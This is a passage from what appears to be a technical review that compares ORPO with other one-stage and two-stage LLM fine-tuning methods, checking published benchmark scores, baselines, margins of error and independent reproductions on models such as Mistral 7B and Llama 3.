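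A few errors appear in both versions. The results section gives Mistral-ORPO-α's lead over Zephyr-α on AlpacaEval 2 as 1.98 points, but the scores differ by 2.98. It also gives the highest win rate over SFT on HH-RLHF as 78.0 per cent, but the table shows 84.0. These errors do not affect the conclusions, and the first understates ORPO's lead.

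## Reported results for other merged objectives

Developers of five other methods that combine SFT with preference learning have published benchmark scores. Three of the methods train a base model in a single run, as ORPO does. *Intuitive Fine-Tuning* (IFT; Hua, Qi and colleagues, 2024) uses only good answers. *Triple Preference Optimization* (TPO; Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2024) adds a third, "gold" answer for the model to imitate. *UFT* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) trains the model to match a score attached to each answer. Answers from an SFT dataset get the top score of 1, so one loss covers both these and the rated answers from a preference dataset.

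The other two methods are further from ORPO's claim. ASFT could train a base model directly, but *ASFT* tests it only on a model that Meta had already tuned for chat. In *PAFT*, Pentyala, Wang and colleagues (2024) run SFT and preference training in parallel and merge the resulting weights.

Work on merged objectives has continued. *Learning to Align, Aligning to Learn* (2025) proposes another unified approach, but it also cites findings that preference training needs an SFT model to converge stably. The current version of the UFT paper is from May 2026.

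The table compares each method with DPO, which follows an SFT stage or starts from an already tuned model.

| Method | Starting model | Training data | DPO baseline and its tuning | Method's scores | Baseline's scores | One stage from a base model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFT | Mistral 7B | 60,000 UltraFeedback and 60,000 UltraChat answers | SFT on 200,000 UltraChat dialogues, then DPO on UltraFeedback; same learning rate as IFT | AlpacaEval 2 LC 13.27 | 13.72 | Yes |
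| TPO | Llama 3 8B | 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, three answers each | SFT, then DPO, on the same answers; settings searched | MT-Bench 6.7, Arena-Hard 6.7 | 6.3, 6.1 | Yes |
| UFT | Mistral 7B | 20,000 UltraChat and 20,000 HelpSteer2 examples | SFT, then DPO, on the same data; only SFT tuning described | IFEval 46.0, MT-Bench 6.78, AlpacaEval LC 8.28 | 26.6, 4.81, 1.05 | Yes |
| UFT | Qwen 32B | As above | As above | IFEval 64.1, MT-Bench 8.67, AlpacaEval LC 13.79 | 47.5, 8.64, 9.83 | Unclear |
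| ASFT | Llama 3 8B Instruct | UltraFeedback | DPO from the same model; same learning rate as ASFT | Arena-Hard 32.5, MT-Bench 8.05 | 31.8, 8.03 | No |
| TPO | Llama 3 8B Instruct | UltraFeedback prompts with newly generated answers | A DPO model released by another team | Arena-Hard 42.4, MT-Bench 8.2 | 40.9, 7.7 | No |
| PAFT | Mistral 7B | UltraChat for SFT, UltraFeedback for DPO | SFT, then DPO, on the same data; Zephyr's settings | Average of six tests 65.2 | 63.5 | No, two merged runs |

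Scores are comparable only within a row. For example, the Arena-Hard comparisons on Llama 3 8B Instruct used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge for ASFT and GPT-4o for TPO.

### Chat quality after one run

In its best result, Intuitive Fine-Tuning (IFT) nearly matched SFT followed by DPO without using any preference pairs. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 13.27 per cent, against 13.72 for the two-stage pipeline and 8.67 for plain SFT on the same answers. IFT differs from plain SFT in its loss, which mixes the model's own predictions into its input and gives more weight to tokens that affect the rest of the answer.

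Part of that gain may come from the learning rate. Hua and colleagues list a single rate, 5 × 10⁻⁷, for all their runs. That is one-sixteenth of the rate Hong and colleagues used for ORPO, and it may have been too low to train the plain SFT model adequately. Hua and colleagues also chose each method's checkpoint by its average benchmark score, which slightly inflates all the scores.

The table of IFT results appears to contain an error that makes IFT look better than it is. It lists length-controlled (LC) win rates of 11.33 for Mistral-ORPO-α and 10.99 for Zephyr-β, both below IFT's 13.27. Those two numbers exactly match the raw win rates in the ORPO paper, so they probably belong in the next column, for raw win rates. IFT's raw win rate is 9.95, lower than both.

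UFT appears to have a much larger advantage. On Mistral 7B it scored 6.78 on MT-Bench, while SFT followed by DPO scored 4.81. Its length-controlled win rate was 8.28 per cent, compared with 1.05 per cent for SFT followed by DPO.

But the two-stage model was almost certainly faulty. After SFT alone, Mistral scored 6.33 on MT-Bench, and its average answer length on AlpacaEval was 908. After DPO, the average length rose to 5,654, close to the base model's 6,554. The model had apparently lost the ability to end an answer. Two other preference losses, KTO and UNA, produced the same failure, which suggests a problem in the shared set-up, such as the chat template or the marker that ends an answer.

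Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the "alignment tax", the loss of earlier abilities during preference training. But Tunstall and colleagues improved the same base model's chat scores with SFT followed by DPO. UFT gained only 0.45 points on MT-Bench and 0.21 on AlpacaEval over SFT alone.

The Qwen experiment is a better test because the two-stage models worked. UFT's single training run did as well as two runs on the same data. It scored 8.67 on MT-Bench, compared with 8.64 for the DPO model. On AlpacaEval it scored 13.79 per cent, compared with 13.75 per cent for SFT followed by UNA, the team's own earlier preference loss.

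That result may not apply to a true base model. Wang and colleagues call Qwen 32B a base model, but it scored 7.97 on MT-Bench before they trained it, compared with 3.15 for Mistral. It could already hold a conversation, so UFT did not have to teach it the format of an answer.

### Mathematics and the quality of the SFT stage

TPO's largest gains are on tests of knowledge and reasoning. With 10,000 prompts, it raised Llama 3 8B's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, to 52.2 per cent, while SFT followed by DPO reached 36.7 per cent. TPO also did better on chat with only 5,000 prompts, scoring 6.2 on MT-Bench against DPO's 5.5, and 4.4 per cent on Arena-Hard, where DPO scored below 0.5 per cent.

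The design was unusually fair. For each prompt, Saeidi and colleagues selected three UltraFeedback answers whose ratings differed by at least half a point. TPO trained on all three at once. The two-stage models used the same answers, first running SFT on the gold one and then preference training on the other two. The team also tuned the settings for every baseline.

But the SFT stage seems to have damaged the model. After SFT on 10,000 gold answers, it scored 59.1 per cent on the knowledge test MMLU. In Pentyala and colleagues' experiments, the same base model scored 65.3 per cent after SFT on UltraChat, the same score TPO reached. TPO may therefore have outperformed mainly by preserving the base model's existing knowledge.

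Saeidi and colleagues provide further evidence for this explanation. They kept DPO's 10,000 preference pairs but gave it SFT models trained on more gold answers:

| Training of Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | MMLU | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on 10,000 answers, then DPO | 36.7 | 59.4 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| SFT on 20,000 answers, then DPO | 49.8 | 63.0 | 6.6 | 7.1 |
| SFT on 40,000 answers, then DPO | 46.8 | 62.3 | 6.6 | 7.8 |
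| TPO on 10,000 prompts | 52.2 | 65.3 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

Doubling the SFT data removed most of TPO's lead on GSM8K and reversed its lead on Arena-Hard. Saeidi and colleagues conclude that TPO needs less data, and the table supports that for this setup. It doesn't show that training in a single stage is inherently better, because a gentler SFT run on the original 10,000 answers might also have closed the gap.

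TPO's lead in chat was also inconsistent. With 20,000 prompts, it scored 5.3 per cent on Arena-Hard, and a length-controlled variant scored 6.5. Two other preference losses did better after an SFT stage. CPO scored 7.1, and SLiC-HF, a ranking loss, scored 7.3.

Another experiment suggests that TPO's performance comes mostly from imitating the gold answers, not from the preference pairs. Saeidi and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers in every pair but left the gold answers unchanged. DPO's scores on GSM8K and Arena-Hard fell to zero, while TPO's declined but stayed usable. The researchers present this as robustness to labelling errors, which is a benefit when labels are unreliable.

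TPO's settings support the same conclusion. Under the paper's formula, the gold answer has a weight of 1 in each update, while the other two answers have at most 0.01 each. The imbalance is much smaller if the code averages the SFT term over tokens. The paper lacks a needed control, plain SFT on the gold answers at the same low learning rate as TPO (5 × 10⁻⁷).

IFT's results in mathematics are less striking. It scored 44.7 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 41.5 for SFT followed by DPO and 38.9 for the base model. Its average over five tests was 59.6, about the same as the 59.4 that Hua and colleagues measured for the released Mistral-ORPO-α.

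### Following exact instructions

UFT has the best evidence of a gain on IFEval. On Mistral it scored 46.0 per cent, far above both the faulty DPO model and SFT alone, which scored 29.5 per cent. On Qwen it scored 64.1 per cent, compared with 57.3 per cent for the best two-stage model, which was trained with SFT and then UNA.

UFT's gain on Mistral came only when Wang and colleagues added HelpSteer2, a set of rated answers, to the training data. With UltraChat alone, UFT scored 28.9, slightly less than plain SFT. They did not run plain SFT on UltraChat together with the best HelpSteer2 answers, so it is unclear whether the gain came from the loss or from those answers being good examples of following instructions.

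This objection applies less to the Qwen comparison, because the two-stage UNA model used the same data and a closely related loss. The 6.7-point lead is therefore some evidence that training on both datasets at once helps. Wang and colleagues do not specify which of the four IFEval accuracies they report.

### Starting from a chat model

ASFT's best result is on Arena-Hard, where it raised the win rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 21.9 to 32.5 per cent, compared with 31.8 for DPO and 28.4 for ORPO. The figure of a 48 per cent improvement is relative to the starting score, and the absolute gain is 10.6 points.

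The methods score about the same on MT-Bench. With GPT-4 as the judge, ASFT scored 8.05, DPO 8.03 and ORPO 8.01. With GPT-4 Turbo, DPO came first with 7.08 and ASFT scored 7.05. *ASFT* states that such small differences may be random.

The paper also compares ASFT with ORPO on BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. After training on UltraFeedback, ASFT scored 42.4 on BLEU-4, ORPO 41.0 and the original model 25.6. These scores are weak evidence of better instruction following, since a good answer can use different words from the reference.

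*ASFT* concludes from its analysis of the gradient that the method is not sensitive to the initial model. All its experiments start from the same instruct model, so they do not test this conclusion and cannot show whether ASFT could replace an SFT stage.

Saeidi and colleagues also ran TPO on instruct models. The clearest gain was on Mistral 7B Instruct, where TPO scored 27.2 per cent on Arena-Hard and DPO scored 19.9. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, TPO led by only 1.5 points, 42.4 against 40.9. When they used a lower-ranked answer as the middle one of the three, TPO scored 38.9 and fell behind DPO.

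Even an apparently harmless change could produce a difference of that size. TPO's Arena-Hard scores dropped by 1.2 to 1.6 points when the team kept the total batch size at 256 but changed how many examples it loaded into memory at each gradient accumulation step.

### Parallel training

Pentyala and colleagues wanted to prevent preference training from erasing what a model had learned in SFT. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. They trained one set with SFT and another with DPO, both starting from the same base model. A penalty pushes most of the weights in the SFT set towards zero so that the two sets interfere less when merged.

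On Mistral 7B, the best merged model averaged 65.2 per cent over six tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, while SFT followed by DPO averaged 63.5. The team tried five ways of merging the weights, and even the weakest averaged 64.1. On Llama 3 8B the lead was larger, 66.3 against 58.8. But the SFT-then-DPO model scored below SFT alone (62.5), so its DPO stage may have gone wrong.

PAFT still needs two training runs, so it is an alternative to the usual order of the stages, not a test of a merged loss. The six tests are also a poor measure of chat quality. DPO applied directly to Mistral averaged 63.3 on them, almost the same as SFT followed by DPO, although Tunstall and colleagues found that skipping SFT made that model much worse at conversation.

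### Safety results

The IFT, TPO, UFT and ASFT papers report no results on a harmlessness or safety benchmark. *ASFT* acknowledges that it pays less attention to safety and honesty. It includes training on HH-RLHF, which contains human judgments of harmlessness, but evaluates the resulting models only on text overlap. Saeidi and colleagues leave safety to future work.

Wang and colleagues describe teaching a model to reject harmful requests as the core idea of alignment, but they do not test whether UFT does this. Their closest measure is TruthfulQA, on which Mistral scored 54.1 per cent after UFT and 47.8 after SFT followed by DPO. They interpret gains on this test as better "bias and ethical performance". But TruthfulQA measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and a truthful model may still comply with a dangerous request. PAFT's main comparison also includes TruthfulQA but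 no test of refusals.

### Baselines and margins of error

In the base-model experiments, the two-stage baseline was trained on the same data as the new method for TPO, UFT and PAFT, but not for IFT. Only Saeidi and colleagues describe searching for good settings for every baseline. Equal data did not make all the comparisons fair, because the SFT stage in the TPO study and the DPO stage in UFT's Mistral experiment both produced unusually weak models.

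Three of the five papers, those on ASFT, IFT and TPO, used ORPO as a baseline and reported beating it. Only Hua and colleagues, in the IFT paper, ran ORPO as its inventors intended, directly on a base model. IFT led by 0.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 in that comparison, and ORPO was trained with a λ of 0.25, the value Hong and colleagues had chosen for Phi-2, instead of the 0.1 they had used for Mistral. In the TPO paper, Saeidi and colleagues ran ORPO after an SFT stage, and *ASFT* applied it to an instruct model. Wang and colleagues criticise ORPO's performance but did not include it in their experiments.

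None of the papers reports standard errors with its main scores. The table below estimates them from the number of prompts, treating each prompt as a win or a loss and the two models' results as independent. For AlpacaEval, the table uses the standard errors of about one point that Hong and colleagues reported at similar win rates.

| Comparison | Lead in points | Approximate standard error of the lead |
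|---|---|---|
| ASFT over DPO, Arena-Hard | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| ASFT over ORPO, Arena-Hard | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| IFT over ORPO, AlpacaEval 2 LC | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| UFT over SFT then UNA, IFEval (Qwen) | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| TPO over DPO, GSM8K (10,000 SFT answers) | 15.5 | 1.9 |
| TPO over DPO, GSM8K (20,000 SFT answers) | 2.4 | 1.9 |

Only UFT's lead on IFEval and TPO's first lead on GSM8K exceed two standard errors, and accounting for variation between training runs would make the standard errors larger. Wang and colleagues trained six versions of Mistral with UFT, using between 16,000 and 260,000 UltraChat examples. The models' MT-Bench scores ranged from 6.25 to 6.83, with no consistent trend as the number of examples increased. UFT's gain of 0.45 over plain SFT on that benchmark is smaller than the 0.58 difference between the highest and lowest of these scores.

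## Results from other groups that re-scored or retrained ORPO

Other researchers can check ORPO's results by rerunning the benchmarks on a released model, which tests whether its developers measured the scores correctly. They can also train a new model with the ORPO loss to see whether the method works for other people.

Most other groups applied ORPO to a model that had already been through SFT or that its developer had tuned for chat. Their results show how well ORPO works as a second stage, but not whether it can replace separate SFT and preference-optimization stages.

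### Mistral-ORPO-β on public leaderboards

ORPO's developers cite a length-controlled (LC) win rate of 14.7 per cent for Mistral-ORPO-β from the official AlpacaEval leaderboard. Their paper gives only the raw win rate, 12.20 per cent. Correcting for length raised the score, so the model's answers were probably shorter overall than GPT-4 Turbo's, and length is unlikely to have inflated the raw win rate.

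An AlpacaEval leaderboard entry may not be an independent measurement, because AlpacaEval asks contributors to run their own model on the instructions, have the automatic judge score the answers, and submit the results. The file history of KAIST AI's *mistral-orpo-beta* page on Hugging Face includes an update titled "Add official results for AlpacaEval". "Official" here means that the result appears on the leaderboard, and the developers may well have produced it themselves.

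The reported win rates for mistral-orpo-beta are close. *Llamacpp Quantizations of mistral-orpo-beta*, a compressed version of the model uploaded by a user called bartowski, keeps the original page's metadata, which lists a raw AlpacaEval 2 leaderboard win rate of 12.57 per cent. The ORPO paper reports 12.20 per cent, a difference of well under one standard error. On AlpacaEval 1, the leaderboard figure is 91.16 per cent and the paper's is 91.41.

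Comparing models from the same period helps show whether 14.7 per cent was a good score. The table combines LC win rates from Dubois and colleagues with others from *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), a paper on another preference loss.

| Model (2023–2024) | AlpacaEval 2 LC win rate |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SFT on UltraChat | 8.4 |
| Mistral-ORPO-β (7B) | 14.7 |
| Mistral 7B, SFT then DPO | 15.1 |
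| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 17.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 23.7 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 26.0 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 30.2 |

Mistral-ORPO-β was competitive with open research models built on Mistral 7B, but it scored below Mistral's own chat model of the same size. Mistral has not published that model's training data, so the gap is weak evidence about ORPO's loss.

KAIST AI released another ORPO model, Mistral-ORPO-Capybara-7k, in March 2024. It also started from the base version of Mistral 7B, but was trained on multi-turn conversations from the Capybara dataset. Featherless, in *kaist-ai/mistral-orpo-capybara-7k* (2024), describes the model's performance on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval as strong, but this adds no independent evidence because Featherless is a vendor that hosts the model.

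### A one-stage model in the SimPO comparison

SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) uses the average log-probability per token as its score, as ORPO does, but has no SFT term. Its loss is:

L_SimPO = −log σ( β·log P_w − β·log P_l − γ )

The difference between the two scores should exceed the margin γ, which is a positive number. Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with eight other losses, including ORPO and DPO, in four set-ups. They had a reason to want SimPO to do well, but no obvious reason to favor ORPO over DPO or DPO over ORPO.

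The SimPO paper states in a footnote that its ORPO runs started from the same SFT models as the other methods. In the setup based on Mistral 7B, however, it used the released Mistral-ORPO-β, which KAIST AI trained without an SFT stage. The ORPO row for that setup therefore compares a one-stage model with a two-stage pipeline, contrary to what the footnote suggests.

The two-stage models in the table went through SFT on UltraChat, and the DPO model then trained for one epoch on UltraFeedback. All figures except the MT-Bench grades are percentages.

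| Test | SFT only | SFT, then DPO | Mistral-ORPO-β |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, LC | 8.4 | 15.1 | 14.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 6.2 | 12.5 | 12.2 |
| Arena-Hard | 1.3 | 10.4 | 7.0 |
| MT-Bench, GPT-4 as judge | 6.3 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| MT-Bench, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 4.8 | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| MMLU | 60.10 | 58.48 | 63.20 |
| TruthfulQA | 40.35 | 53.06 | 47.91 |
| GSM8K | 28.13 | 21.76 | 42.15 |

Meng and colleagues may have copied their two AlpacaEval 2 scores for ORPO instead of measuring them again. Both match the published scores to the last digit shown, and a fresh run would usually differ by a few tenths because models sample their answers at random on this benchmark. The Arena-Hard score and the MT-Bench grade from GPT-4 Turbo have no counterpart in the ORPO paper.

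Mistral-ORPO-β matched the two-stage model on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. On Arena-Hard it scored 3.4 points lower, a gap of about 1.9 standard errors if the results are independent, so it is probably worse on demanding technical prompts.

The DPO model here is a stronger baseline than those in the ORPO paper. Meng and colleagues followed Zephyr's recipe but searched for the best learning rate and β. Their model's raw win rate was 12.5 per cent, compared with 10.99 for Zephyr-β, and that gain is enough to erase ORPO's original lead. Overall, on Mistral 7B, one run of ORPO roughly matched a well-tuned two-stage pipeline in general chat. It did so without the 200,000 UltraChat dialogues, although it benefited from Argilla's cleaned preference data.

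Hua and colleagues trained an ORPO baseline from the base model for their IFT paper and got a similar result. Despite its low learning rate, the baseline scored just over one point below SFT followed by DPO on AlpacaEval 2, a difference within the margin of error.

### Knowledge and mathematics

The results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning allow a direct check of the released model:

| Test | ORPO paper | Meng and colleagues |
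|---|---|---|
| ARC | 60.7 | 61.0 |
| MMLU | 59.5 | 63.2 |
| HellaSwag | 85.0 | 84.1 |
| Winogrande | 79.6 | 78.6 |

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ran these tests on submitted models, gives 79.2 per cent for Winogrande. Three of the four leaderboard scores are within about a point of the paper's. The MMLU scores differ by too much for sampling error on a test of about 14,000 questions, so the difference probably comes from the test set-up. The leaderboard's MMLU score is the higher one, so the paper did not overstate ORPO's result here.

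The one-stage model, Mistral-ORPO-β, stands out in mathematics, scoring nearly twice as high as the DPO model on GSM8K. Meng and colleagues found that mathematics performance generally declined after preference training, with ORPO as the main exception, and they suggest that its SFT term prevented the decline.

The models' different starting points are a more convincing explanation for the Mistral result. Hua and colleagues measured 38.9 per cent on GSM8K for the base model, while the UltraChat SFT model in this comparison scored 28.13. That SFT stage seems to have lowered the model's score by about ten points before preference training began, and Mistral-ORPO-β never went through it. Saeidi and colleagues' experiments with TPO suggested similar damage.

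Meng and colleagues also tested ORPO on Mistral 7B Instruct, and the results help to separate the two explanations. ORPO lowered the GSM8K score from 40.49 to 36.85 per cent, while DPO left it almost unchanged at 40.33. The drop is only about 1.9 standard errors, but the score should not have fallen if the SFT term protects mathematical ability. The advantage of one-stage training in these experiments was probably that it avoided a harmful SFT dataset. Two-stage training with better SFT data could provide the same benefit.

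### ORPO as a second stage

In the other three set-ups, Meng and colleagues trained ORPO themselves, starting from a Llama 3 8B model after SFT on UltraChat and from two instruct models. *RainbowPO* repeated one of these comparisons. The table gives LC win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Study | Starting model | Its own score | ORPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Llama 3 8B after SFT | 6.2 | 12.2 | 18.2 | 22.0 |
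| Meng and colleagues | Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.1 | 24.5 | 26.8 | 32.1 |
| Meng and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 26.0 | 28.5 | 40.3 | 44.7 |
| *RainbowPO* | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 22.92 | 22.91 | 37.95 | 47.96 |

ORPO scored lower than DPO each time, and on Llama 3 8B Instruct it barely changed the starting model's score. In the *RainbowPO* experiment, the raw win rates were 22.59 per cent for ORPO and 37.36 per cent for DPO, a difference of nearly eight standard errors. The DPO model also scored higher with Llama 3 70B as a second judge.

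The Arena-Hard results are more mixed. ORPO scored below DPO on both Llama 3 models (10.8 against 15.9 per cent after SFT, and 25.8 against 32.6 per cent on the instruct model). On Mistral 7B Instruct it scored higher than DPO, 20.8 against 16.3 per cent, a gap of about 1.8 standard errors. ORPO's weakness as a second stage is therefore clear on Llama 3 but uncertain on Mistral.

Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the results in Meng and colleagues' comparison. They tried four values of λ from 0.1 to 2.0 and four learning rates from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 × 10⁻⁶, and reported the best result for each method. They trained every method for one epoch, which had worked best in preliminary runs. *RainbowPO* also used one epoch for the comparison in the table. Its three-epoch comparison, with further tuning, included DPO and SimPO but not ORPO.

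### What the SFT term does after SFT

A derivation in *RainbowPO* shows how close ORPO's preference term is to SimPO's loss. If the chosen answer is already the more likely one, then:

L_OR ≤ −log σ( (log P_w − log P_l) / (1 − P_l) )

The right-hand side is SimPO's loss with no margin and with β equal to 1/(1 − P_l). For likelihoods of 0.5 and 0.4, β is 1.67 and the bound is 0.524, only slightly above ORPO's actual preference loss of 0.511. Apart from the margin and a somewhat different scale, ORPO therefore differs from SimPO mainly in its SFT term.

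When Meng and colleagues ran SimPO on Mistral 7B Instruct with the margin set to zero, it scored 30.9 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, still 6.4 points ahead of ORPO. The difference in scale may explain part of this gap, because SimPO's β was 2.5, but ORPO's SFT term seems the most likely cause.

*RainbowPO* tested the effect of adding an SFT loss on the chosen answers to a version of DPO with length-normalised scores. The length-controlled win rate fell from 44.27 to 39.90 per cent with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, but only from 61.37 to 60.42 per cent with Llama 3 70B.

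The training data may explain why the SFT term brings so little benefit. For the instruct models, both teams sampled five of the model's own answers to each prompt, scored them with a reward model, and used the best and worst as the preference pair. The SFT term, which dominates ORPO's updates when λ is small, therefore trains the model to imitate text it already produces.

These results suggest that a developer who already has a good SFT model should use DPO or SimPO instead of ORPO, but they are not evidence against using ORPO on a base model.

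### The footnote on base models

In the SimPO footnote, Meng and colleagues also write that starting ORPO from the SFT models "yields better results than starting from base checkpoints". If that is generally true, ORPO works better as a second stage after supervised fine-tuning than as a single stage that replaces separate fine-tuning and preference optimization.

They give no scores for the runs from base models, so the size of the difference is unknown. The learning rate could also have affected the result. The highest rate in their search was 1 × 10⁻⁶, one-eighth of the rate Hong and colleagues used and one-twentieth of the rate Meng and colleagues used for their SFT stage. If they searched the same range for the base models, those models may have learned too slowly to become good assistants in one epoch. The footnote is weak evidence by itself, but it is a reason to run a proper comparison,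 as Gorbatovski and colleagues later did.

### IFEval with four training seeds

None of the groups discussed here re-scored Mistral-ORPO-β and Zephyr-β on IFEval with the same set-up, so the original 10.5-point lead remains unconfirmed.

Yao and colleagues compared ORPO with DPO and SFT under equal conditions, but started from Mistral 7B Instruct instead of a base model. Each method trained on 10,000 UltraFeedback examples for one epoch with the same learning rate. The figures are means over four seeds, followed by the standard deviation between runs.

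| Training | IFEval, prompt level | IFEval, instruction level | MT-Bench (GPT-4o as judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 52.7 | 65.2 | 7.41 |
| SFT | 52.3 ± 0.6 | 63.5 ± 0.7 | 6.71 ± 0.08 |
| DPO | 54.9 ± 0.7 | 66.5 ± 0.6 | 7.08 ± 0.06 |
| ORPO | 54.3 ± 0.6 | 65.8 ± 0.6 | 7.42 ± 0.05 |

ORPO and DPO are level on IFEval. Their means differ by 0.6 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.5 even before accounting for the choice of prompts. ORPO's gain of 1.6 points over the starting model is large compared with the variation between runs, but it could disappear on a different set of 541 prompts.

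With the same starting model and data, the choice between ORPO and DPO hardly affected how well the model followed exact constraints. This makes it less likely that ORPO's loss produced Mistral-ORPO-β's 10.5-point lead over Zephyr-β. The lead probably came from the training data or the test set-up. A merged run from a base model could behave differently, so the experiment doesn't settle the question.

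On MT-Bench, ORPO kept the starting model's score, while DPO and SFT lowered it. ORPO's 0.34-point lead over DPO is consistent across seeds, but the benchmark has few questions, and the methods shared a learning rate that may have suited ORPO better. Meng and colleagues found that the best learning rate varies between methods and strongly affects scores.

Which method scored higher also depended on the training data. Yao and colleagues trained the same model on 742 pairs filtered for agreement between several automatic evaluators. DPO scored 7.35 on MT-Bench and ORPO scored 7.32. Filtering raised DPO's score by 0.27 points and lowered ORPO's by 0.10, so ORPO's lead on the unfiltered pairs can't be attributed to its loss function alone.

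Results were similar for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct trained on UltraFeedback. Its IFEval score rose from 58.5 per cent to 59.0 with ORPO and 59.2 with DPO. Its MT-Bench score fell from 7.85 to 7.75 with ORPO and 7.55 with DPO. In both experiments, ORPO changed an already capable model less than DPO did. Smaller changes are useful when the training data are no better than the model's existing answers, but they also limit how much the model can improve.

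### A small student experiment

Three students on a Stanford reinforcement-learning course reported a much more favourable result for ORPO in 2025. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with and without SFT first, then used a reward model to compare each trained model's answers with those of the SFT model on 1,000 UltraFeedback prompts.

| Training | Win rate against the SFT model |
|---|---|
| ORPO without SFT | 70.1% |
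| SFT, then ORPO | 87.4% |
| SFT, then DPO (two versions) | 52.3%, 57.4% |

One-stage ORPO improved on the SFT model by more than either two-stage DPO model did. But ORPO after SFT did even better, so even this experiment isn't evidence that skipping SFT is best.

Its results deserve little weight. The model was tiny, and the students ran each configuration only once and used a β of 0.5 for DPO, five times the usual value. The prompts came from the same dataset as the preference pairs, while the SFT model had trained on other data. Raising the maximum answer length from 512 to 1,024 tokens also cut ORPO's score on the course leaderboard from 0.19 to 0.07 and DPO's from 0.16 to 0.07, a much larger effect than the choice of method.

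### Safety

None of these groups tested whether ORPO models refuse harmful requests or how often they produce harmful answers, and none repeated the original HH-RLHF experiment.

Meng and colleagues acknowledge that SimPO does not explicitly address safety or honesty and that UltraFeedback mainly concerns helpfulness, but they take SimPO's TruthfulQA results as a sign of potential for safety training. ORPO has no advantage over DPO on TruthfulQA. Mistral-ORPO-β scored 5.2 points below the DPO model, and on Mistral 7B Instruct the two methods were almost equal, at 66.33 and 66.71 per cent. These scores do not measure how an ORPO model responds to a dangerous request.

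### Which original claims other groups have checked

The table covers re-scoring and retraining by the groups above, but not the experiment by Gorbatovski and colleagues, which was designed to compare one-stage training with two-stage training.

| Original claim | Released model re-scored? | Method retrained? |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-ORPO-β scores 12.20% on AlpacaEval 2 | Leaderboard figures agree, but may come from the developers | Hua and colleagues, from the base model with other settings; slightly behind two-stage DPO |
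| Mistral-ORPO-β scores 7.32 on MT-Bench | Meng and colleagues list 7.3, and 5.8 with a different judge | Only from instruct or SFT models |
| Mistral-ORPO-β leads Zephyr-β by 10.5 points on IFEval | No | Yao and colleagues, from an instruct model; no lead over DPO |
| Mistral-ORPO-β keeps its general knowledge | Yes, with similar or higher scores | Not separately tested from a base model |
| ORPO beats SFT followed by DPO on Phi-2 | No | No |
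| Llama-2 with ORPO beats Llama-2 Chat | No | No |
| ORPO beats SFT and PPO on OPT models, including on HH-RLHF | No | No |
| ORPO gives more consistent answers to one instruction and more distinct answers to different ones | No | No |

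## Controlled comparisons of one stage with two

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared one-stage with two-stage training using the same base model and data. One-stage ORPO improved on SFT about half as much as DPO did as a second stage. The team may have stopped searching for good one-stage settings too early, so the real gap could be smaller.

Other research supports training on both kinds of data at once, because a model can forget in the second stage what it learned in the first.

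### The experiment on Llama 3.1 8B

Every model started from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and trained only on 61,135 preference pairs from UltraFeedback. The SFT stage used the chosen answers from those pairs, so the two-stage models had no training text that the one-stage models lacked.

The team searched for good settings separately for each starting point:

- From the base model, with the merged loss: learning rates of 6, 8 and 10 × 10⁻⁶, λ at 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, and one or two epochs.
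- From the SFT model: learning rates of 5, 7 and 10 × 10⁻⁷, for one epoch. The SFT stage itself lasted one epoch at 6 × 10⁻⁶.

With 128 pairs per batch, two epochs of one-stage training take about 955 updates, as many as one epoch of SFT plus one of preference training.

The table gives win rates in per cent, with standard errors in parentheses. The 95 per cent intervals for Arena-Hard extend 0.7 to 1.8 points on either side of the win rate.

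| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | AlpacaEval 2 LC | AlpacaEval 2 raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.7 (0.43) | 4.5 (0.63) | 3.5 |
| One-stage ORPO | 14.8 (0.71) | 10.3 (0.95) | 8.4 |
| One-stage ASFT | 14.5 (0.73) | 10.2 (0.94) | 7.5 |
| SFT, then ORPO with its SFT term | 13.4 (0.69) | 9.3 (0.91) | 7.7 |
| SFT, then ASFT with its SFT term | 11.4 (0.63) | 7.5 (0.83) | 7.5 |
| SFT, then alignment-only ORPO | 24.1 (0.84) | 17.8 (1.17) | 15.3 |
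| SFT, then alignment-only ASFT | 16.4 (0.72) | 11.9 (0.99) | 10.6 |
| SFT, then DPO | 23.4 (0.85) | 20.0 (1.18) | 17.5 |

One-stage ORPO beat plain SFT by 8.1 points on length-controlled win rate, about half the 16.7-point gain from DPO as a second stage. On Arena-Hard, ORPO gained 4.9 points, about a third of DPO's 14.0.

The two-stage version of ORPO led the one-stage version by 9.3 points on LC win rate, more than eight standard errors. The two-stage version of ASFT led by only 1.9 points, slightly less than two standard errors, though its 3.1-point lead on Arena-Hard is clearer. Alignment-only ORPO was slightly ahead of DPO on LC win rate and slightly behind it on Arena-Hard, but either difference could be due to chance.

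Hong and colleagues' comparison with Zephyr left open whether two-stage training needs more data. In this experiment, the two-stage models used no extra data and still did much better.

### What the SFT term does in each stage

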